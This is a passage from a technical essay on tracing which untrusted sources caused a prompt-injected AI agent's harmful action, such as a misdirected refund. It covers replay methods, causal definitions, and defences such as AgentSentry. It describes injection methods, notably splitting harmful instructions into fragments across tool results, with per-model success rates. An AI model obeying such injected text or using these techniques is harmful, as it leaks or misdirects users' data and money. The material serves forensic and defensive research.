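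An investigator should mask the agent's reasoning in the baseline replays too. Otherwise, the comparison changes both the source and the reasoning, and either could explain the result. Masking may also remove legitimate plans that the agent needs. If masking alone stops the payment, the investigator can restart the agent from a point before it read the source, so that it writes new reasoning in each version.

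Earlier tool calls can also contain the source's content. For example, the agent may have searched for the attacker's account number to confirm the supplier's name. The agent's memory may also hold a copy. Removing the source from where the agent first read it does not remove these copies.

### Running the agent or predicting its behaviour

Some methods never run the agent again. NeuroTaint's judge model, for example, only predicts what the agent would do.

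Bonagiri and colleagues measured how often a related kind of prediction was wrong. In programming tasks, they could run the corrected code. In web-search tasks, a language model judged whether a corrected run would succeed. They manually checked 30 repairs the model had accepted on each of two benchmarks and found that 90.9% and 86.2% were correct. Adjusting for these errors reduced their estimated repair rates from 21.9% to 19.9% and from 44.5% to 38.4%. Because they checked only accepted repairs, the check does not show how many successful repairs the model rejected. Predicting an agent's response to a malicious web page may also be harder than checking an answer to a search question.

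Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour should normally rest on an executed counterfactual. The investigator restores the agent and its environment to a point during the run, changes only the relevant part of the history, and lets the agent continue. They would also accept a predictive method if researchers had validated it against executed tests and reported its error. An investigator could therefore use a judge model to rank forty emails before replaying the most suspicious ones, but a report should not present the model's answer as an observed result.

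### Checking that the replay restores the original state

Rerunning the agent does not guarantee a faithful replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this in a simulated environment where tools occasionally failed at random. They saved 24 states partway through a run and checked each restored copy with a hash, a short fingerprint of the saved data. A fixed script, rather than a language model, then continued from each state.

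The copies had identical hashes, and five copies of each state always behaved alike. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the original run.

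Comparing copies with one another would not have revealed this error, and neither would checking the final result, which never changed because the script kept retrying failed calls. The experiment shows that a common way of checking replays can fail, but not how often this leads to a wrong attribution. In a second environment, the software could silently ignore a restored database because it still held the old one in memory.

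Commercial models add another source of variation. He et al. set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its output, to zero and still saw occasional differences between runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and the outputs matched in none of four comparisons. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. The hosted test was very small, but it shows that investigators cannot assume a model will repeat its output exactly.

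They recommend reporting a "replay certificate", which measures how often restored runs match the original runs when nothing has been changed. Some claims require every step to match. Claims about probabilities require only that the relevant behaviour occurs at a similar rate in the restored runs, within a margin chosen beforehand. They reviewed earlier methods and found none that had been published with the measurement its claims required.

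For the refund, the investigator can run the whole task several times in a test environment with sources neutralised, and compare how often the agent pays the attacker with how often it does so in untouched replays. If the agent almost never pays the attacker in the untouched replays, neutralising sources will reveal nothing, because the rate can hardly fall any further. The original payment may have been a rare outcome, or the replay may be missing something that made it likely.

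### How many replays are enough

*AgentSentry* gives a formula for the survival rate of an action a over K replays:

p̂(a) = (1/K) × [m(a₁, a) + m(a₂, a) + … + m(a_K, a)]

Here a₁ to a_K are the actions the agent proposes in the replays, and m is 1 if a proposal matches the original action and 0 otherwise.

An observed difference between two survival rates may be chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 with the context untouched and 0.7 with a source neutralised. A standard formula gives the number of replays needed in each condition:

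n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power). With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ = 0.8, the result is 1.569² / 0.04, or about 61.5, so the investigator needs 62 replays in each condition.

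Five replays in each condition are far too few to detect a difference of this size. In about a third of such experiments, the action would occur at least as often with the source neutralised as with it left intact. A standard exact test would detect the difference only about 2% of the time. Five replays can still be enough for a very large effect, such as a fall in the action's probability from 0.9 to 0.05, which the same test would detect about 83% of the time.

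The required number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Survival rate, untouched | Survival rate, source neutralised | Replays needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 199 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | about 3,800 |

Testing forty emails at 62 replays each, plus 62 for a baseline, takes 2,542 replays. At a 5% significance level, about two of the forty would appear to matter even if none did. Dividing the significance level by forty corrects for this, but each condition then needs about 131 replays.

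These calculations assume that the replays are independent. If a model gives the same output every time, 62 replays provide no more information than one. If the original agent ran at a higher temperature, setting the temperature to zero to stabilize the results also means testing a different agent.

AttriGuard runs only one replay for each decision and can mistake ordinary variation for an attack. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it reduced completion of ordinary travel tasks by roughly 20%. These tasks needed as many as 18 tool calls, and He and colleagues attribute the drop to legitimate calls that did not reappear in the replay. A defence may accept such errors to decide quickly, but an investigator with days to work can run more replays.

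### Crossing two changes

AgentSentry also uses one replay per condition in its reported tests, so each survival rate is either 0 or 1. Its design is more informative than the small number of replays suggests, because it varies both the user's request and the content that the tools returned. It runs the agent with neither changed, with each changed alone, and with both changed. It replaces the request with a fixed probe question about whether the content is trying to control the agent. It replaces the content with a version that omits the passages the probe identified as instructions.

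One test case shows how this works. A user asks the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contains hidden instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The agent first looks up a contact, which is part of the user's task. Two steps later, it tries to read the unread email. The published scores imply the following survival rates:

| Request | Tool content | Looking up the contact | Reading unread email |
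|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Original | 1 | 1 |
| User's request | Cleaned | 1 | 0 |
| Probe | Original | 0 | 0 |
| Probe | Cleaned | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most useful for attribution. The agent still looks up the contact when AgentSentry cleans the calendar entry, so the lookup does not depend on the hidden instructions. Reading the email does depend on them, and AgentSentry blocks that action. The agent then goes on to arrange the lunch.

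The rows with the probe are harder to interpret because the probe both removes the user's request and gives the agent a new question to answer. When the agent saw the probe, it reported the hidden email instructions but did not propose exactly the same call. This doesn't establish that reading the email required both the user's request and the hidden instructions, because the probe, like any other placeholder, can itself change the action.

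In tests by the method's designers, no attack succeeded against it in 949 cases with each of three models, so the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate was 0% to 0.39%. AttriGuard's average attack success rate in the same tests was between 1.54% and 7.26%, although He and colleagues had reported zero. The two teams used different models and sets of attacks, so the results do not show which defence would work better elsewhere.

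The same design can test two sources. For the refund, it would require replays with A and B intact, only A neutralised, only B neutralised, and both neutralised. Single-source ablation never neutralises both.

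## What the results mean when sources act jointly

Single-source ablation can mislead an investigator even when the replays have no noise, meaning each version of the context either always leads to the harmful action or never does. This is because the effect of neutralising one source depends on what the other sources contain.

A solo test helps show how the sources acted jointly. The investigator keeps one tainted source and neutralises all the others. If the action still occurs, that source was enough to cause it, given everything the investigator left unchanged, such as the user's request, the system prompt and the trusted sources.

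### Five ways in which sources can combine

Here are five versions of the misdirected refund. In each, the replays start before the agent reads any source, so they include the policy page's influence on the directory lookup.

- B only. The user has already told the agent to use the supplier directory, so the policy page (A) changes nothing. The directory entry (B) supplies the attacker's account.
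- A and B. The agent opens the directory only because the policy page sends it there. This is a conjunctive cause, a set of sources that produces the action together, though no smaller part of the set does.
- A or B. Both pages list the attacker's account, and the agent would take it from either. These are redundant causes, since each would have produced the action without the other.
- Any two of three. The agent pays an account only if two sources agree on it. The policy page, the directory entry and an email (C) all list the attacker's account.
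- (A and B) or (C and D). The policy page sends the agent to the directory, and a help article (C) sends it to an invoice archive (D). The directory and the archive both list the attacker's account. If one route yields no account, the agent tries the other.

The table shows the results that noiseless tests would give. A minimal sufficient set is a set of tainted sources that produces the action by itself and stops doing so if any member is removed.

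| Pattern | Minimal sufficient sets | Neutralising this source alone stops the payment | This source alone produces the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | {B} | B | B |
| A and B | {A, B} | A, B | none |
| A or B | {A}, {B} | none | A, B |
| Any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | none | none |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | {A, B}, {C, D} | none | none |

Two rules explain every entry. Neutralising one source stops the action only if that source belongs to every minimal sufficient set, because any set without it would still produce the action. A source passes the solo test only if it is a minimal sufficient set by itself. Both rules assume that no source counteracts the others and that the action never occurs once all the tainted sources are neutralised.

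Redundant sources also affect the choice of placeholder. If both pages list the attacker's account, putting the supplier's genuine account in B creates a conflict that was not in the original run. The agent might notice the conflict and stop, which would make B wrongly appear necessary. A placeholder without any account number avoids this, and the agent can still take the number from A.

### Conjunctions that single-source ablation detects

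Leave-one-out tests can find causes that act jointly in a plain conjunction, contrary to the common claim that they miss joint causes. When the payment depends on both A and B, neutralising either one stops it, so the investigator finds both.

The mistake comes later, if the investigator names only the source with the highest score, as NeuroTaint usually does. Suppose the attacker receives the money in all 20 untouched replays, in 3 of 20 with B neutralised and in 4 of 20 with A neutralised. The survival rate falls by 0.85 for B and 0.80 for A, a difference of one replay. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a real difference of that size would take about 900 replays per condition. Even a real difference would not make A unnecessary, because it might only mean that the agent sometimes opens the directory without being told to.

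Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give an example of the loose claim in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They study teams of language-model agents that answer medical questions, and estimate how much each agent contributed to the team's score. In one case, a method that considers every combination of agents credited agent A with 3 points, B with 11 and C with none. Leave-one-out credited only B, with 8 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out loses credit for cooperation even without redundancy.

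Both methods would produce exactly these figures if B could earn all 14 points alone and A could earn 6 of the same points alone. A's contribution would then be redundant, and no cooperation would be involved. If A and B had needed each other for all 14 points, leave-one-out would have credited each with 14.

### Causes that single-source ablation misses

When sources A and B are redundant causes, each is enough on its own to make the agent misdirect the refund. If the investigator neutralises them one at a time, the agent still misdirects the refund because of the source that remains, so both sources score zero.

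Jiang and colleagues describe the same failure when three agents give identical perfect answers. Removing any one of them leaves the team's score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives none of them credit. In a test with four agents, they measured the correlation between the leave-one-out ranking and a reference ranking, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.443 in the standard setting and 0.000 in a redundant one. These agents were cooperating on a task, not reading an attacker's text, but the same arithmetic applies to tainted sources.

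Some scores give duplicates zero by design. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes RISE, which measures how much information each part of the context adds about the output once all the other parts are known, then divides each result by the total. When the context contains a text and an exact copy of it, neither adds information once the other is known, so both score zero. RISE is meant to stop repetition from making a text look more important than it is.

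This is a reasonable aim for explaining ordinary answers, but it would help an attacker who posts the same instruction twice, because both copies would score zero. If an innocent source were the only other one with any effect of its own, dividing by the total would then raise its share to almost 100%, however small the effect. Sengupta and colleagues open with an example in which two people give a traveller the same directions, and say that the first person should get the credit and the second almost none. Their formula cannot produce this result because it treats identical copies alike.

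Single-source ablation can also miss a conjunction when another combination of sources is enough to cause the same action. If any two of three sources are enough, neutralising A still leaves B and C. If either of two conjunctions is enough, neutralising A breaks the route through the directory but leaves the route through the archive intact. In both cases the payment goes through in every single-source test, and a careless investigator might conclude that outside content didn't cause it.

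### Reading the two tests together

Unlike removing one source at a time, the solo test detects redundant causes, because each one still produces the payment when the others are gone, but it misses every conjunction. In the "A and B" version of the refund, if only A is kept, the agent opens a directory that doesn't contain the attacker's account, and if only B is kept, the agent has no reason to open the directory.

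Together, the tests distinguish the first three patterns in the table. The last two give the same results, because in both, neutralising any single source does not stop the payment and no source produces it alone. If neutralising all the tainted sources does stop the payment, there must be at least two minimal sufficient sets, each with at least two sources, and no source can belong to all of them. To find out which sources belong to these sets, the investigator has to neutralise sources in groups.

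In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) use solo tests on models that receive two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. They classify a case as "either" if each input alone leads to the answer the model gave with both, and as "both" if neither does. With more than two sources, however, some may not have been needed even if none is enough alone.

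They also asked the models what they would have answered from each input alone. On the film task, the models' predictions implied that both inputs were needed in 14.3% of cases, while the actual tests showed 38%. The models underestimated how often both inputs were needed on all four tasks. These tasks involved questions about images and text rather than attacks, but the result is another reason to be wary of tools that predict an agent's behaviour without running it.

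### Neutralising every source as a control

If the agent pays the attacker in both solo tests, A and B may each be enough to cause the payment, or the agent may pay even without them, for example because the user pasted the attacker's account number into the request. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to neutralise both sources at once. Javadov and colleagues had no condition with neither input, so a model that always gave the same answer would also count as "either".

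*Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists all 16 ways in which an outcome can depend on two factors that are each present or absent. In its main example, a worker smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Because he became ill with both factors present, only 8 of the 16 are possible. If neither factor can prevent cancer, 5 remain: both factors were needed, only smoking mattered, only asbestos mattered, either was enough, or the cancer would have occurred anyway.

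Nobody can observe the same worker again without the cigarettes, so Luo and colleagues need further assumptions and data on another outcome to estimate how likely each pattern is. But an investigator can replay the same agent under all four combinations, and if the replays had no noise, the results would identify the pattern exactly.

They would also reveal sources that work against each other. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a fraudulent supplier, while one web page (B) warns against the payment and another (A) falsely claims that the warning is out of date. Neutralising A stops the payment because the warning then takes effect, and the agent pays if only A is kept. A therefore looks like the only cause on both tests, just as B does in the first row of the table. But the agent also pays when both pages are neutralised, because the user's request is enough. A did cause the payment,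 but only by cancelling the warning, and an investigator who skipped the control would wrongly conclude that the fraud began with A.

### Effects too small to detect one at a time

Real replays are noisy, and several sources may each make the action somewhat more likely. In an invented example, five emails all urge an agent to use the attacker's account for a payment. The log-odds of the payment, log(p / (1 − p)), are −4 with no emails, and each email adds 1.5.

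| Emails left in place | Probability of the payment |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.02 |

Together, the emails raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.97. But neutralising one of them lowers it by only 0.09, and keeping just one leaves it only 0.06 above the level with none. An investigator who counted only effects of at least 0.10 would judge all five emails harmless on both tests. By the same formula as before, detecting the fall from 0.97 to 0.88 would take about 130 replays in each condition.

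Jiang and colleagues suggest a threshold of this kind for deciding whether one piece of text supports another. Removing the earlier text has to lower the probability of the later text by at least a set amount. They add that alternative sources require joint interventions, in which the investigator removes several sources at once. Weak sources that add up also require joint interventions. Neutralising three of the five emails would lower the probability of the payment by 0.70.

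A small drop in single-source ablation can also come from redundancy. Suppose two pages act independently, and each produces the payment with probability 0.90 when the other is neutralised. With both intact, the probability is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, so neutralising one lowers it by 0.09, the same drop as for one of the five emails. The solo test distinguishes the two cases, because the probability of payment is 0.90 with one page alone and 0.08 with one email alone.

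### The but-for test and its limits

Lawyers and philosophers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Single-source ablation is an experimental version of the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In negligence cases, according to Robertson (2009), courts imagine the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to be non-negligent, change nothing else, and ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

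The replay equivalent of a court's test is to correct the directory entry rather than delete it. The test also depends on whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. If neutralising a source lowers the survival rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the harm would still probably have happened, so the source fails this version of the test despite its large effect.

Redundant causes fail the but-for test even without noise. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, reject the test as a general criterion for this kind of reason, although they describe it as dominant in modern philosophy, law and economics. They prefer the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. That set must be insufficient without the condition, but another set could also have produced the outcome.

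In the "A or B" refund, {A} is a sufficient set and A is necessary to it, so A is a cause. The same is true of B. When any two of three sources are enough, {A, B} is sufficient but {B} alone is not, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, B and C are causes, as are all four sources when either of two pairs is enough. NESS therefore identifies every contributing source in all five patterns.

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and Wright (1985) began to develop it in detail in *Causation in Tort Law*. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars regard Wright's account as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

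### What counts as sufficient

Halpern (2014) objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the NESS test doesn't define "sufficient". He uses an example from Wright in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The shot caused her death, not the poison. Yet poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to be sufficient for her death, which would make the poison a cause under the test.

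Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that this adds nothing to sufficiency, because if she drinks the poison, she dies whether or not someone kills her first. He also asks where the list of conditions should end, since the poison would not have worked if Pamela had been immune or had received an antidote. Wright later defended the test in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) by arguing that NESS requires causal sufficiency, which is more than a logical or statistical connection between the conditions and the result.

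In replays, a set of sources is sufficient if the action occurs when the investigator keeps only that set and leaves the background unchanged. The set therefore doesn't need to include background conditions, but it can pass this test without having contributed to the original action. Suppose the agent finds the attacker's account on page A and pays. Page B lists the same account, but the agent would have opened B only if A had listed none. When the investigator replays the run with B as the only source, the agent opens B and pays, so B passes the test for sufficiency even though it played no part in the original payment.

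Restricting the test to tainted sources rules out B here, because the agent never read it. The restriction doesn't help when the agent has read both pages and used only one. If both contain the same number, you can't tell from the payment call which page the agent copied it from.

### Halpern's modified definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached these cases with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. An investigator can then change one variable and calculate what follows. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised their definition of a cause. Under the revised version, a set of facts X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

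1. The facts in X and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had been different in some way, while some set of other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the other two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. This means that setting X to another value x′, while holding the variables W at their actual values w, makes the outcome φ false.

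Halpern illustrates the definition with a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, only the pair is a cause, and the lightning and the match are each "part of a cause". The two cases therefore have different results under this definition, but not under the NESS test.

When sources don't influence one another, these causes are the minimal blocking sets. Neutralising every source in a blocking set stops the action, and the set is minimal if neutralising only some of them doesn't. The "A and B" refund has two minimal blocking sets, {A} and {B}, while the "A or B" refund has only {A, B}. When any two of three sources are enough to cause the action, every pair is a minimal blocking set, because neutralising two leaves only one. When either "A and B" or "C and D" is enough, the investigator has to break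 both conjunctions, so the sets are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

NESS and the modified definition identify the same individual sources as causes, provided no source works against the others. Neutralising any source in a minimal sufficient set, along with everything outside the set, stops the action. If that source had stayed in place, the action would still have happened, because the whole sufficient set would have remained. The source is therefore essential to a blocking set. The definitions differ in how they group the sources.

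The earlier versions of the definition allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have. In the "or" fire, if the arsonist is supposed to have dropped no match, the fire depends on the lightning. The same reasoning applies to the match, so each is a cause by itself. But allowing such changes can also make irrelevant facts count as causes. Halpern gives the example of a lamp that lights when at least two of three switches are in the same position. When two switches match and the third does not, the earlier versions still count the third as a cause, because its position would have mattered if one of the others had been set differently.

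An investigator could make a similar mistake. Suppose an agent pays whenever two sources agree on an account. The directory entry and an email list the attacker's account, and an honest policy page lists the genuine one. If the investigator defines the outcome as "the agent made a payment", the earlier versions would count the honest page as a cause, but the modified version would not. Defining the outcome as a payment to the attacker also avoids the error.

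Under all three versions, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause. An investigator can therefore trust a positive result from single-source ablation if the tests are noiseless. A negative result doesn't rule out the source as a cause until the investigator has also tested for redundancy.

### Holding a backup in place

The modified definition also handles the page that the agent never opened. In Halpern's version of the problem, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Neither throw is a cause under the but-for test. Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hit the bottle, and holds fixed the fact that Billy's did not. With that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because holding actual facts fixed never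 makes the outcome depend on it.

In the same way, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the agent never opened page B. Neutralising A then stops the payment, so A is a cause. To hold this fact fixed, the investigator can either make B unavailable in both the baseline and the test, or stop each replay at the agent's next proposed call, as AgentSentry does. The second method works because an agent that asks to open B has not yet paid anyone.

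A free-running replay would give a different result, because the agent would open B and pay. Both replays are valid. The replay with B held back identifies the page the agent relied on, while the free-running replay shows whether cleaning that page would have prevented the payment.

### Degree of responsibility

The definitions so far classify each source as a cause, part of a cause, or neither. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number:

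degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

They use elections as an example. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. An agent that follows the majority of eleven documents works the same way. Each poisoned document has a degree of 1 if the attacker poisoned six of them, and 1/6 if the attacker poisoned all eleven.

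When the refund depends on both A and B, each has a degree of 1. When either is enough, each has a degree of 1/2, because neutralising one makes the other necessary. Each source also has a degree of 1/2 when any two of three are enough, because neutralising C makes both A and B necessary. The same is true when either of two separate pairs is enough but each pair needs both its sources, because neutralising one source in a pair makes both sources in the other pair necessary. The degree therefore cannot distinguish the last three patterns.

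Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". He discusses alternatives that give some variables more weight or count how many different changes would make a cause decisive. Psychologists have found some evidence that people judge responsibility roughly in line with the formula, although later work indicates that they also consider how many ways a cause could have been decisive.

Chockler and Halpern point out that if three parts of a system each have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. Low degrees like these can reassure an engineer, but they can alarm someone investigating an attack, because an attack that uses three poisoned pages with a degree of 1/3 each can still work after any two are removed.

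Two conjunctive causes each have a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a total. Luo and colleagues do use shares, dividing responsibility equally between smoking and asbestos whether the cancer required both or either alone was enough. It is therefore impossible to tell from these shares alone whether removing one factor would have prevented the illness.

Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty about the facts with the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. None of them knows who had the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

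Ten identical malicious emails, each sufficient by itself, would also have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 each. An investigator who reports "0.1 per email" should explain whether one unknown email caused the action or all ten were sufficient. In the first case, single-source ablation will find the email. In the second, it will find nothing, and removing nine of the emails will not stop the attack.

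### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to the five patterns, assuming the sources do not influence one another. A set in braces counts as a single cause.

| Pattern | But-for causes | NESS causes | Causes under the modified definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | B | B | B | 1 for B, 0 for A |
| A and B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 1 each |
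| A or B | none | A, B | {A, B} | 1/2 each |
| Any two of A, B and C | none | A, B, C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 1/2 each |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | none | A, B, C, D | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} | 1/2 each |

The definitions give the same results for the first two patterns but different results when sources are redundant. Chockler and Halpern base their degree of responsibility on an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, in which A and B are separate causes in the "or" case, so each can have its own degree. Under the modified definition, only the pair is a cause.

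Halpern says he knows no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. An investigator's choice of definition depends on the decision at hand. Someone who can fix only one source before the agent runs again needs the but-for causes, and if there are none, no single fix will work. Someone choosing which group of sources to remove needs the causes under the modified definition. A team that wants to correct every contributing source needs all the NESS causes, including sources whose removal would have changed nothing this time. The degree of responsibility roughly indicates how much backup the attack had.

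These answers all depend on how the investigator describes the case. Halpern discusses an example from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. If each defendant could discharge only all of its effluent or none, the 13-unit discharge is not a cause, because the 15 units were enough alone and the 13 were not. If the first defendant could have discharged any amount, the 13-unit discharge is also a cause under the earlier definition, because the injury would have depended on it had the first defendant discharged only 4 units. Halpern suggests choosing the description based on what the defendants could actually control.

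When an investigator tests whole web pages, each page is either left intact or neutralised completely. If the investigator instead divides a long page into passages and neutralises them separately, a second page that seemed irrelevant may turn out to matter once part of the first has gone. Dividing sources makes sense when the attacker could have edited individual passages, or when the people making the repair can edit them.

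The results also depend on how the harm is described. Suppose page A lists one of the attacker's accounts and page B lists another. The agent pays the account on A, but without A it would have paid the account on B. If the harm is "the agent paid the account on page A", A is a but-for cause and B is not a cause. If the harm is "the agent paid the attacker", the two pages are redundant and single-source ablation finds neither. The narrower description helps trace this payment, while the broader one shows that removing A would not have kept the money from the attacker.

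## Evidence that agents act on combined inputs

The refund patterns are invented, so they do not show whether agents act on combinations of sources. A direct test would take two separate tainted sources and replay the run under four conditions: both intact, only the first neutralised, only the second neutralised, and both neutralised. Recent experiments cover parts of this design and show that agents can combine text from separate tool results and act on it, at least when an attacker has tuned the text to the model. They show little about how often this happens in practice.

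### Instructions split into fragments

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent will piece together a harmful instruction from two fragments, neither of which states it in full. A generic cue tells the agent to combine the fragments but does not name the action or its target. They tested seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, each on 81 combinations of an ordinary user task and a harmful goal, such as leaking or deleting data. For each combination, an automated search repeatedly revised the attack in response to the agent's behaviour, using at most 129 agent runs.

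On average, the search found a working attack for 61.4% of the combinations when the attack split the instruction into fragments, and for 32.8% when it stated the whole instruction openly. The benefit of fragments varied by model. With GPT-4.1 the two figures were almost the same (58.0% and 56.8%), and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, followed the fragments in only 8.6% of combinations.

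These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, which is different from how often a finished attack would work if repeated. If every version of an attack had only a 2% chance of working, at least one of 129 attempts would still succeed about 93% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether both fragments were necessary. They took the successful attacks on four of the models, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of the same length, and ran each altered attack three times. The published percentages imply these totals:

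| Parts left in place | Successes in 732 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 0 | 0% |
| Cue and first fragment | 20 | 3% |
| Cue and second fragment | 104 | 14% |

Most of the attacks therefore seem to have needed both fragments. The exceptions were mostly in a few settings. When Gemma 4 31B read email, the attack succeeded in 29.3% of runs with only the second fragment and the cue.

Lee and colleagues selected attacks that had already succeeded once, so the comparison has the same weakness as using a recorded run as the baseline. Their main results do not show how often the complete attacks succeed when repeated, so the effect of removing a fragment could be much smaller than a fall from 100% suggests.

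With the same four models, the search also found no working fragmented attack in a short context, but it succeeded for 75.3% of combinations when the context contained about 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text. This supports Pakhomov and Nijkamp's recommendation to keep the context the same length, because shortening it could by itself stop the harmful action.

### Fragments in separate tool results

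In the main experiment, both fragments and the cue arrived in the same retrieved content. If an investigator treats each email or page as one source, these attacks have a single cause, and removing one source at a time should reveal it. The fragments become separate causes only if the investigator divides the source into passages.

Lee and colleagues also placed the fragments in separate tool results, which tests joint causes more directly. The search succeeded for 40.7% of combinations when about 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text were added, and for 47.6% when about 16,000 were added. The table gives the results by model. Both fragment columns use about 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and the attacks with a complete instruction had none.

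| Model | Complete instruction | Fragments in one source | Fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

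In this test, some models readily combined text from different tool results, while others almost never did. The difference between the last two columns does not isolate the effect of separating the fragments, because Lee and colleagues also changed other parts of the attack.

When the fragments are in separate tool results, the main experiments don't test removing just one of them. If the fragments behave as they did within one source, neutralising either tool result would usually stop the action, so single-source ablation would identify both, while solo tests would usually identify neither. A filter that inspects each tool result separately would also be at a disadvantage, because neither result contains the whole instruction.

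This makes conjunctive causes a realistic concern, but the attacks were designed to require two fragments, so their success rates do not measure what share of real attacks work this way. Redundant causes require less skill from an attacker, who can post the same text in two places.

### Joint failures in a team of agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, found joint causes in nearly every failure they examined, but the failures involved no attacker or untrusted source. They studied a team of language-model agents that answered school mathematics problems. A planner organised the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They introduced faults based on a published classification of failures in such teams, and generated three sets of 480 cases.

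The failure was classified as joint in 56 of 57 incidents in one set (98%), 43 of 47 in a second (91%) and 39 of 41 in a third (95%). The reported range of 95–98% is wrong because the second set falls below it. The total across all three sets is 138 of 145, or about 95%.

In these incidents, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to combine the answers by the declared rule. Suppose the rule is to take the majority answer and only one solver is wrong. The wrong answer can become the final answer only if the aggregator also breaks the rule. Correcting either agent would prevent the failure, so both are but-for causes.

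A high share of incidents in a team like this will almost inevitably be joint failures. When a safeguard catches an error, there is no incident to count, so most counted incidents are ones where the safeguard failed too.

The share also depends on counting a neglected duty as a cause. The duty defines what the aggregator should have done, which is the baseline for judging what it did. Someone who assumed that the aggregator merely passes answers along would probably name only the solver as a cause. Counting neglected duties would also change the number of causes in the refund case. If the agent had a duty to confirm new accounts with the user, every misdirected payment would have at least two causes, the directory entry and the missing check, even when only one source was involved.

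Du and Chen found a similar pattern in Who&When, the benchmark of failed agent runs. In 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent during the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. Du and Chen identified these roles from the agents' names. The logs cannot be rerun, so nobody can test whether speaking up would have changed the result.

### What the error scores measure

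Du and Chen also compared methods for assigning responsibility within the team. They define a method's responsibility error as the total distance between the values it assigns and the reference values:

error = Σ |r̂_p − r_p|

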